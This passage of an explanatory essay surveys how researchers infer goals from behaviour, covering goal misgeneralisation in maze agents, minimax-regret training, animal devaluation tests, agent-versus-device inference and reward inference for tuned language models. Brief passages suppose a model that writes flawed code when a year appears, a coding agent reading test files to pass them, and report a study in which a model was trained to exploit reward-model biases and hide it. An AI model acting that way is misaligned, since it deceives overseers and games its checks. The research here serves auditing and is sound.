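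The agents in each experiment were trained the same way except for the *random seed*, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. In one experiment, 512 agents learned to reach a white line. Exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving around the maze efficiently. Testing a network therefore reduces ambiguity about that network's policy, but another network trained the same way may behave differently. Langosco and colleagues had found consistent results across several seeds, but so few seeds are unlikely to reveal a one-in-500 exception.

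### Do the choices add up to a consistent ranking?

A single forced choice is weak evidence of what an agent would do with other objects. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) gave each agent 276 different choices.

Their agents moved around mazes of 8 × 8 squares. The goal was one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring) in one of three colours (black, red or blue), which makes 12 possible goals. Reaching it earned a reward of 1, and every other step carried a penalty of 0.1. The researchers trained twelve agents on one goal each, then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy on a second goal, which was red or black. This added 96 agents, for a total of 108 in the main analysis.

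For the tests, Brown and Young added a fourth colour, green, and two new shapes, circles and hollow diamonds. This gave 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. They put each pair in 100 mazes and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

The agents had never had to choose between these objects during training, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the agent chooses by the rule given earlier for noisy comparisons of trajectories, with scores in place of returns. Under this rule, the odds multiply, so an agent that chooses a red cross over a red ring three times as often as the reverse, and a red ring over a blue ring twice as often, should choose the red cross over the blue ring six times as often. No set of scores could match preferences that ran in a circle. Brown and Young fitted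 the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score, compared with about half expected from guessing. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, and excludes pairs where the choice was nearly even.

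The tests remove a lot of ambiguity about the policy, because they show what each agent does in 276 kinds of maze it had not trained in. They also narrow down the reward, since any reward that ranks the objects very differently is now a poor fit. But the scores reflect both what an agent wants and what it can do. If a network has trouble detecting green rings, they will get a low score even if the network would go to every one it detected. Choices can also be consistent without much of a goal, since a machine that always moved towards the darkest object would have a perfectly consistent ranking.

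### Goals from earlier training

Brown and Young found that agents often kept earlier goals after training on new ones. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, and it also came to value crosses.

The order of training mattered when the two goals had a feature in common. An agent that already pursued one red object before training on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The first agent's preference for red grew stronger instead. When the goals had nothing in common, the researchers saw no strong effect of order.

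Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model of training. Each feature has a value, and an object is worth the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the goal is worth some target amount. The table below simplifies their model. All values start at 0, the target is 4, and each increase is split equally between the goal's two features.

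| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, training on the red diamond has already raised the value of red to 2, so the red cross starts at 2 and needs only 2 more. Red and cross gain 1 each. Cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. Diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Psychologists use a similar model to explain why an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a bell that later accompanies the light.

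In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. The model has 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents, and it predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs with a clear preference, or 79% when the comparison excluded runs in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last goal scored 77% and 72%. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well as the full model, so order has a real effect but explains little of the overall variation. When Brown and Young fitted the full model only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the choices of two-stage agents much better than guessing.

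These feature values are not unique, because adding 1 to every colour's value and subtracting 1 from every shape's value leaves each object's value the same. Choices between the objects cannot remove this ambiguity about the reward, but it is harmless as long as every object has one colour and one shape.

### Why shape won in 2026 and colour in 2022

On average, Brown and Young's agents followed shape more than colour. Brown and Young connect this with earlier findings that convolutional networks, the usual type for images, tend to classify objects by shape. But Langosco's agents also used convolutional networks and preferred the yellow gem, so the type of network can't explain the difference by itself.

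The choice of shapes may partly explain the result. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the strength of a feature was 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and for pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Diamonds were weaker than red or blue, and the agent trained only on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Black was a poor guide to the goal because the walls were also black. If diamonds had been the only shape and red and blue the only colours, the same experiment might well have shown a preference for colour.

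Shapes were also much easier to recognise in Brown and Young's mazes, where each square was 16 pixels wide in the network's input image. In Langosco's largest mazes, each square was only two or three pixels wide. But most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents chose the yellow gem over the red line even when the shapes were clear, so visibility can be only part of the explanation.

The backgrounds may also matter. Brown and Young's agents could find black goals, so their floors must have been lighter than black. On a white floor, a red cross and a blue cross both appear as dark crosses in the green channel. An agent that relied on that channel would treat them alike and would seem to have shape as its goal. On a black floor, red and blue objects have no channel in common. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two studies also used different networks and training.

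Another reason for doubt is that Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that the seed alone can change a preference, so a result for one agent could be an accident. Averaging over many agents reduces this problem for general patterns such as the strength of crosses.

### Why ordinary training tolerates a proxy

The tests above were run on agents after training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) ask when training itself will separate an intended goal from a *proxy goal*, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

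Let R be the intended reward and R' the proxy. V_R(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ under R, and the policy can see which level it is in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define two kinds of level:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that maximises V_R' also maximises V_R.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that maximises V_R' falls more than C short of the best possible V_R.

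For example, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is instead in the opposite corner, eight steps from the mouse, and γ is 0.9, the best possible return is 0.9⁷, about 0.48. A mouse that goes to the old corner and stays there gets nothing, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.9⁷.

The definition treats the two goals differently because it depends only on whether pursuing the proxy can make the agent lose any intended reward. It also requires only *some* proxy-following policy to do badly. For example, if a wall blocks the old corner, every policy is equally good for the proxy, including one that finds the cheese and one that avoids it.

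Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing on the other 99%. On the 1% it can lose at most everything, so its average loss is at most

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Real training never finds a perfect policy. If it stops once it is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can stop at the policy that follows the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the acceptable loss, some acceptable policy is optimal for the proxy everywhere. If every level after deployment is C-distinguishing with C = 0.4, that policy will lose more than 0.4 on average.

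The theorem shows that ordinary training can, but need not, end with the wrong goal, since a policy that seeks the cheese is also acceptable.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels with the highest *regret*, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible return under the intended reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same loss but average it over possible rewards.

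The mouse that follows the proxy has an average regret of at most 0.01 over the training mix, but its regret on a single distinguishing level can be close to 1. An adversary that chooses levels to maximize regret will therefore keep placing the cheese away from the corner until the mouse follows the cheese. *Minimax-regret* training searches for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible.

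The guarantee holds because the policy can see the level, so one policy can act optimally on every level and have no regret. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels the adversary could choose, including the mix it meets after deployment. The proof doesn't depend on the proxy, so the designer doesn't need to know which proxies exist.

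This protection holds only if the adversary can produce levels that distinguish the goals, so it doesn't cover situations that the simulator can't create. The reward must also be correct on those levels, which means that someone must already have decided what the agent should do when the cheese is not in the corner. If the adversary finds levels that are only nearly the worst, the bound loosens by the difference.

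The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything relevant. Suppose in some levels the cheese lies behind one of two identical doors, and the mouse has time to open only one. It can't avoid regret in these levels, so its worst-case regret stays high whatever it does elsewhere. Once its regret on ordinary levels is below that unavoidable amount, minimax-regret training no longer pushes it to improve on them.

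Such training limits how far the agent's behaviour can fall short of the intended goal on any level the adversary can produce, so there is much less ambiguity about the policy on those levels. Ambiguity about the reward remains, because an observer can't distinguish between goals that require the same behaviour there.

### How well minimax regret worked

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds based on Langosco's games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the agent received the dish's position six times to make the dish an easier proxy to learn. The third usually had three keys and ten chests, but its distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

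In the corner and keys games, agents given ordinary training pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to stop this. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

The researchers compared this with two approximations to minimax-regret training. *Prioritised level replay* stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them again. *ACCEL* also makes small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, to get more levels of the same kind. Both methods require the best possible return on a level, which the researchers either computed exactly with a path-finding program or estimated by the highest return the agent had achieved there.

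In the corner game, every regret-based method trained the mouse to go to the cheese when only 1% of the levels distinguished between the goals, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable. It prevented most of the failure in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

Exact regret is rarely available outside small test games, and the estimates could fail badly. In the keys game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. An agent that collects too many keys seldom gets a high return by chance in a level with few chests, so its best past return is below what was possible and the estimated regret is too low. The adversary then skips the levels that would have taught the agent most.

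If training started with no levels that distinguished the goals, prioritised level replay had none to repeat, and ACCEL's standard edits could not create any. When the researchers allowed edits that could create them, such as moving the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL was able to prevent goal misgeneralisation.

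## How can a goal be told apart from a habit?

The test with the passable wall didn't show whether the CoinRun agent had a goal or only a habit of pressing one button. Inverse reinforcement learning can't settle this, because it assumes that a reward explains the behaviour.

Psychologists call a stored response to a situation a *habit*. A rat with a habit of pressing a lever presses it whenever the lever is there, even if it no longer wants the food it delivers. A rat with a goal presses because it expects food and wants it. The two rats can behave identically throughout training. The experiments described so far kept the agent's reward fixed and changed the environment. An experimenter can instead separate a goal from a habit by leaving the lever as it is and changing how much the rat wants the food.

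### Making the outcome unwanted

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the other food. When the rats were allowed to press again, the lever no longer delivered anything, and the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control rats. This procedure is now called *outcome devaluation*.

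The experimenters created the aversion by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until the rats ate less of it (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). The control group matters because illness might make a rat less active in general. Adams and Dickinson checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong.

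The lever must deliver no food during the test, because a rat that pressed it and got a disgusting pellet could learn from that to stop. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) models the task as two steps, pressing the lever and then going to the food tray, with a reward of 1 for the food before the illness and −1 afterwards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, pressing is worth 0.9 during training. After the illness, a rat that recalculates the value gets 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 and stops. A rat that has stored the value 0.9 for "press" keeps pressing, because the illness changed its experience of the food, not of the lever.

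More recent experiments often use each animal as its own control. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice drank as much as they wanted for 45 minutes before each test. On one day they drank the flavour they had earned by pressing, and on another day they drank a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the earned flavour.

A rat that keeps pressing doesn't necessarily have a habit, though. Balleine and colleagues taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Half the rats got the lithium chloride straight after a session with the sugar water, and the other half got it six hours later, which was too late to put them off the sugar water. In a test the next day, the rats that had got it straight away performed the second action less than the others,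 but the first action just as often. The F statistic, which compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, was 11.9 for the second action and below 1 for the first. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce an F above 4.6 about one time in twenty.

In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again after the illness also performed the first action less often. They seem to have known all along what the action led to, but needed to taste the sugar water to find out that they no longer liked it. An experimenter who skipped this tasting would have mistaken the rats' outdated information about the outcome for a habit.

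Balleine and colleagues attribute the drop in the second action to a Pavlovian process, in which expecting food directly strengthens or weakens whatever the animal does close to the food. If they are right, an animal can pass a devaluation test without choosing the action for its result.

### Does practice turn a goal into a habit?

The textbook view is that extensive training turns a goal-directed action into a habit. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off*, Adams first found that devaluing the reward reduces lever pressing after moderate training but not after extensive training, and many later studies repeated the result.

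Dickinson argued in 1985 that an animal that presses at a steady rate for weeks loses track of the connection between pressing and food, because it no longer experiences what happens when it presses less. In his account, this loss matters rather than the amount of training, so the reward schedule should make a difference. On a *ratio* schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so pressing twice as fast earns twice as much. On an *interval* schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so extra presses earn little.

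Experiments with ratio schedules largely support him. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extended training, and that their sensitivity appeared to grow. The rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* pressed for alcohol on a ratio schedule for at least 100 sessions. As a group they still pressed much less if they had just had alcohol, although sensitivity rose over time in some rats and fell in others.

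Children show a similar effect with the amount of practice held constant. The lecture slides *Training Effects* describe a 2011 experiment by Klossek, Yu and Dickinson in which three- and four-year-olds performed two actions to see two different video clips. One group could always choose between the actions, while the other had only one available at a time. Both groups performed each action equally often. The children then watched one clip until they were tired of it. Those who had trained with a choice now preferred the action for the other clip, while those who had trained without one performed both actions equally.

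Sensitivity to devaluation can rise with training before it declines. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi (2017) tested groups of ten or eleven rats after 2, 8 and 16 days of training on an interval schedule. Only the 8-day group responded to devaluation. Rats have little time to form a habit in two days, so the 2-day group's insensitivity probably has another cause.

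Researchers have found it even harder to produce habits in adults. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts, including efforts to repeat the only earlier study in which extra training had made healthy people insensitive to devaluation. That study had rewarded people with sweets and corn chips. In some of the later experiments, the researchers told participants that an outcome had lost its value, which may have prompted them to think about goals.

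These results are hard to interpret partly because the test measures habits indirectly. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* criticises the common definition of a habit as a loss of goal-directed control. On that definition, any animal that fails the test counts as acting from habit, even if it failed because it was confused, had a poor memory or still quite liked the food.

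### A two-step game for people

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and co-authors introduced a game in which the player first picks one of two symbols. The left symbol leads to screen A on 70% of turns and to screen B on the other 30%, and the right symbol does the reverse. On the second screen, the player chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly from turn to turn, so the player has to keep learning.

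The informative turns are those with an unusual transition. Suppose a player picks left, lands on B, which happens only 30% of the time, and wins. A player who repeats whatever paid off will pick left again, while one who plans will pick right, which leads to B more often. If both screens were worth 0.5 before the win and B is worth 0.6 after it, left is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and right is worth 0.57. The players' choices fell between these two patterns, and Daw and co-authors concluded that people combine planning with learning by trial and error.

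Later work has questioned this conclusion. Thomas Akam and co-authors showed in 2015 that a player can imitate planning with a short list of rules, such as "after a win on B, pick right" and "after a loss on B, pick left". With enough practice, a player could follow these rules without thinking about where the symbols lead. In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed that the opposite mistake is also possible, because people who plan but misunderstand the game can look as if they are partly learning by trial and error. With better instructions, the players behaved almost entirely like planners.

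Trial-and-error learning may also not be the right model of habit, because a player who repeats whatever was rewarded is still responding to rewards. Kevin Miller and co-authors proposed in 2019 that habits come from repetition alone, so that people repeat an action because they have often done it before, whether or not it was rewarded. The two-step game was not designed to detect habits of that kind.

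### What infants see in a reach

In Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiments, the observers were infants. Nine-month-olds watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys until the infants lost interest. The experimenters then swapped the toys, which separates the two explanations of the reach, as moving the cheese does for the mouse. In some tests, the hand took its old path and so grasped the other toy. In others, it took a new path to the old toy.

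Infants tend to look longer at events that seem new. Woodward's infants looked longer when the hand grasped a different toy than when it took a different path, which suggests that they paid more attention to which toy the person reached for than to how the arm moved. They didn't show this pattern when a rod about the size of the arm touched the toy. The effect for hands was weaker in five-month-olds and clear in six-month-olds, who didn't show it for a mechanical object that grasped the toy.

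The main rival explanation is that the infants had learned to associate the hand with the toy. They could then notice that a hand with a different toy was a new combination without having any idea of a goal. The tests with the rod don't rule this out, because infants may pay more attention to what a hand touches than to what a rod touches.

In 2005, Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon reported a result that is harder to explain this way. Five-month-olds watched a self-moving box approach one of two objects, and reacted much as Woodward's infants had. But when there was only one object at first and the experimenters added another for the test, the infants looked for about the same time whichever object the box approached. In both versions, they had the same opportunity to associate the box with the first object it approached. Luo and Baillargeon concluded that infants infer a preference only when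 the box could have gone elsewhere. That would be good reasoning, since approaching the only object present doesn't show which of two objects the box prefers. However, the added object was new to the infants, and its novelty could have hidden a difference in how long they looked.

### Agents and devices

An observer who can't devalue anything can still ask which explanation predicts the behaviour better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two groups of explanations. An *agent* acts to achieve some goal u. A *device* follows some fixed rule d that links inputs to outputs. The observer averages the predictions within each group:

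M_agent = Σ w_u P(actions | u)
M_device = Σ w_d P(actions | d)

The weights w are prior probabilities and add up to one in each group. If the observer initially considers agents and devices equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_agent/(M_agent + M_device)

In the experiments, an object moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. A device responds to its last move and the kind of square ahead of it. There are 24 such combinations, and each has a separate set of probabilities for the device's four possible moves.

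Consider an object that takes 12 steps along the only shortest route to a balloon. It meets four of the 24 combinations three times each and responds to each combination the same way every time. Under the device explanation, the response to each combination must be inferred separately. With equal prior weight on all probabilities, the first response to a combination has probability 1/4, the second 2/5 and the third 3/6, which multiply to 0.05. The probability for all four combinations is 0.05⁴, or about 0.000006. Under the agent explanation, the probability of picking the right balloon is 1/4, and the probability of 12 steps without a mistake is 1/13, since the object's low error rate must also be inferred from its steps. These multiply to about 0.019. The odds are therefore roughly 3,000 to 1 in favour of an agent, even though a device with four rules would have made the same moves.

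The table gives some of Orseau and colleagues' results. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the behaviour under an explanation, so lower is better. A difference of 6.9 means odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the explanation with the lower score.

| What the object did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
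| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned to another | 64.5 | 92.1 if the goal is fixed, 30.3 if it can change |

The last row shows that the result depends heavily on the set of candidates. The object is almost certainly a device if agents can't change their minds, and almost certainly an agent if they can. A related problem is that the formula only compares the two groups, so it can favour one even when both explain the behaviour badly. It gives the random object a 92% probability of being a device, but neither explanation is any good, and guessing each move with probability 1/4 would have scored 138.6.

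Langosco and colleagues use this comparison to define goal misgeneralisation. A policy meets the definition if it earns little reward in the new environment but the agent explanation predicts its behaviour better than the device explanation does. To check the definition, they generated two kinds of path on a 20 × 20 grid. Some paths led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and the formula gave a 99.99% probability that these came from an agent. Others wandered at random until they met a memorised route, and for these the probability was about 7%. Because they wrote the rules for the paths themselves, the check shows that the formula works on clear cases, not that their trained networks would pass. They note that choosing a useful prior over goals is hard and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

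This notion of an agent differs from the psychologists' notion of a goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play the board game Go well without searching ahead. It only maps positions to moves, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than its list of weights. Yet it would fail a devaluation test, because if losing suddenly became desirable, it would keep making winning moves until someone retrained it. Its training served a goal, and that goal predicts its moves, but the finished network doesn't use the value of winning to choose them.

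### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a choice between two categories. Their *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) measures how much better an observer can predict a policy π by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (log π_β(a|s) − log(1/k))]

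Here π_β is the soft-optimal policy for U, k is the number of actions, and the sum runs over all the agent's decisions. The number β measures how competently the agent pursues U, and the formula uses whichever value best predicts the agent's actions. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the result, because halving β cancels it out.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%, for an average log-probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the score, which is the difference between the two, is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can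 be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could change the sign of the score for an agent that does worse than chance.

If the goal is unknown, the observer takes the highest score over a set of candidate goals. If the set includes utilities for the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as the bottle cap would. If the set leaves out the agent's actual goal, the score can be misleadingly low. The score is also lower when a goal is easy to achieve by accident. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a grid, and the score fell for an agent that was optimal at reaching it.

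MEG compares a goal with random behaviour, so it doesn't by itself separate a goal from a habit. A mouse that always turns left gets the maximum score of 0.69 for pursuing cheese if the cheese is always on the left, but 0 if the cheese is equally often on either side. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the situations used to measure it, and suggest that tests under changed conditions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

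### A long enough list of habits

No finite set of tests can rule out habits. Whatever an agent did in a hundred mazes, a list of a hundred responses could have produced the same behaviour. The list can cover devaluation too, with an entry such as "if pellets have made you ill, don't press". Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about their own method. If the devices include every possible computer program, some of them contain a planner and a goal, so the agent explanation can win only by a limited margin. They suggest also penalising programs for their running time, which would count against a device with a planner hidden inside it.

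The list and the cheese explanation both fit the mouse's past choices, but somebody has to extend the list after each new result. Suppose the mouse reaches an unfamiliar junction with four exits. The cheese explanation predicts one exit, while the list has no entry for this junction and can only give each exit a probability of 1/4. If the mouse takes the predicted exit at ten such junctions, the odds in favour of the cheese explanation rise by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million.

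The argument doesn't count against habits that are as simple as the goal. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold, and Orseau and colleagues regard "it reacts to the temperature" and "it wants to keep the room warm" as about equally short descriptions. For the CoinRun agent, "press right" is at least as short as "get as far right as possible", and both predicted that it would walk on through the wall. They would predict different behaviour in a level where the only way further right starts with a long detour to the left.

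## Can behaviour show what a language model is trying to do?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and it writes a response by picking one token after another. Developers usually make a chat assistant by tuning an existing model. An observer who has both versions can see what the tuning changed, an advantage nobody has with a rat or a farmer.

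### The reward implied by tuning

Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the original model, called the *reference model*, gives response y to prompt x. Suppose developers tune it to earn a reward r(x,y), with a penalty for departing from the reference model. For each prompt, the tuned model π then maximises

E_π[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence* between the two models, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise.

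To find the best π, define a model that raises the probability of well-rewarded responses:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for r turns the first expression into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_r. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π_r, so π_r is optimal for the reward given by the equation above. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds a training method on this equation. The equation is the soft-optimal formula for a single decision, except that a penalty for moving away from the reference model replaces the bonus for randomness.

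Suppose people ask for a cake recipe. The reference model suggests a chocolate cake 20% of the time, and the tuned model does so 80% of the time. If we treat all chocolate recipes as one response and everything else as another, the log-ratios are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so the formula gives chocolate a reward 2.77β higher. If the reference model had already suggested chocolate 80% of the time, the formula would give both responses the same reward. It measures only the change from tuning, so it leaves out any tendency the model already had.

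The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the observer can't determine it from the two models. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the best model unchanged. They also show that the term cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt, which makes it possible to train a model on such comparisons without first fitting a separate reward. The observer can ignore the term unless the model can influence which prompts it gets, for example by steering a user towards another topic.

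Little ambiguity about the reward remains on a known prompt. The policy is far more ambiguous, because nobody has seen what the model does on most prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Anyone who has the network can run it on any of them, but they have to think of the prompt first. A model could write sound code for every prompt that anyone has tried and flawed code for prompts that mention a particular year. The formula doesn't help here, because the reward on one prompt doesn't limit the reward on another.

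### If the model is not an optimum

The formula gives a reward for any two models that assign every response some probability. If someone added random noise to a network's weights, the log-ratio would still be a reward for which the damaged network is optimal. So, as with the bottle cap, finding a reward that fits a model's behaviour is not evidence that the model pursues that reward.

Real tuning also stops before it reaches the optimum, and it samples only some of the possible responses. Suppose the developers rewarded long recipes, and the chocolate recipes in the training data happened to be longer. An optimal model would favour chocolate recipes only to the extent that they were longer, but a real one might learn to favour chocolate even in short recipes. The log-ratio would then show a reward for chocolate that the developers never gave, though it may still fairly describe the model's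 own leanings.

An observer with a second tuned model could check the assumption. If β was 1 in the cake example, tuning with the same reward and a β of 2 should produce chocolate cakes exactly 50% of the time, because doubling the penalty halves the change that tuning makes to the log-ratio between the two responses. Any other percentage would show that at least one of the models is not optimal for that reward.

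### Tools bring the dynamics back

While a model only writes text, each token leads to one known next state, the text so far plus that token. If it searches the web or runs a program, the next state also contains whatever comes back. For an optimal model, the log-ratio for a single step is then

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')] − V(s)

There is again a free number for every state, as in the earlier formula for sequential decisions, here with a discount factor of 1. When the model writes plain text, these numbers cancel when we add up the steps of a response, leaving only the value of the prompt. Tool results break the cancellation, because the value of the result that arrived usually differs from the average over the results that could have arrived.

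Suppose tuning has made a coding agent much more likely to open the file that contains the tests for its program. The tuning may have rewarded opening the file, or it may have rewarded passing the tests, which is easier after reading them. Both rewards can produce the same log-ratios, but different behaviour would earn them if the file no longer contained the tests.

### Two attempts to recover a known reward

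Two recent methods infer a reward from the difference between a model before and after tuning. Their developers tested them on models whose training reward they knew. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a probability distribution over rewards. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to pick out the tuned model's response from five, the other four of which come from the untuned model. The paper shows that the reference probabilities and Z(x) cancel in this task, so the network's scores estimate the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

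| | Bou and colleagues | Beigi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Pairs of short responses to the same prompt, one from each version of the model | 50,000 contrasts between responses from the two versions |
| What the method infers | A distribution over the weights in a linear reward | One network that scores responses |
| Measure of remaining ambiguity | The volume of the distribution | None, apart from variation between three training runs |
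| True reward | A toxicity classifier, or a helpfulness scorer in a second test | Five existing reward models, each in its own test |
| Fit | Prefers the tuned model's response in 75–77% of pairs (toxicity) and about 73% (helpfulness) | Rank correlation with the true reward of 0.81–0.89 |
| New model trained on the inferred reward | About as little toxic text as with the true reward | GPT-4 preferred its responses to the original tuned model's 46–49% of the time |

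Beigi and colleagues claim in their introduction that the correlation was at least 0.89 in every configuration, but their results reach that figure for only one of the five reward models. Correlations that pool responses to different prompts also need careful interpretation, because the data don't determine the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. Any agreement on that part must come from the way the network generalises. The variation between training runs shows how repeatable the method is, but it doesn't show how many rewards fit the data, and three runs could all settle on the same wrong reward.

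Bou and colleagues deserve credit for trying to measure the ambiguity. They update the distribution in five rounds and track the logarithm of its volume, which was −196 with a single round and −897 with five. The drop is so large because small changes in many dimensions multiply into a big change in volume. If the method has one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in the internal state of this model (Llama-3.2-1B), the typical uncertainty about a weight fell by only about 16%. Accuracy hardly changed, at 76.0% for one round and 75.2% for five. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same distribution whether the data arrived at once or in five parts, so splitting the data can't in itself reduce ambiguity.

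More seriously, the method treats the weights as independent. If swear words and exclamation marks always occur together in the data, the data determine the sum of their weights but not how to divide it. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1 and the sum is measured fairly precisely, the true standard deviation of each weight would still be about 0.7, but an approximation that ignores the correlation between them could report 0.1. The reported volume would then fail to show the same kind of ambiguity as in the example of the cheese and the corner.

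Bou and colleagues' retraining test is more informative because training pushes a model towards responses that were rare or absent in the original pairs, and can therefore reveal differences between rewards that the pairs did not. A model trained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by breaking off into fragments such as "Edit. And", while models trained on later rounds' rewards wrote fluent text. The test used the same kind of prompt, however, so a reward that worked in it could fail on other kinds.

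Beigi and colleagues also split their inferred reward into separate features. They looked for features that were unusually active in responses known to exploit flaws in the reward model, for example by padding the answer. They then scored responses by the total contribution of these features. A randomly chosen exploitative response scored above an ordinary one 86–91% of the time, depending on the type of exploitation. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples, so someone must already know what the unwanted behaviour looks like.

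### Searching for an objective that someone planted

In 2025, Samuel Marks and co-authors tested whether investigators could find a language model's objective without knowing what to look for. They first trained the model on documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited the remaining biases, although no training had rewarded this. The goal "do whatever reward models rate highly" predicts that result, which a collection of separate habits wouldn't.

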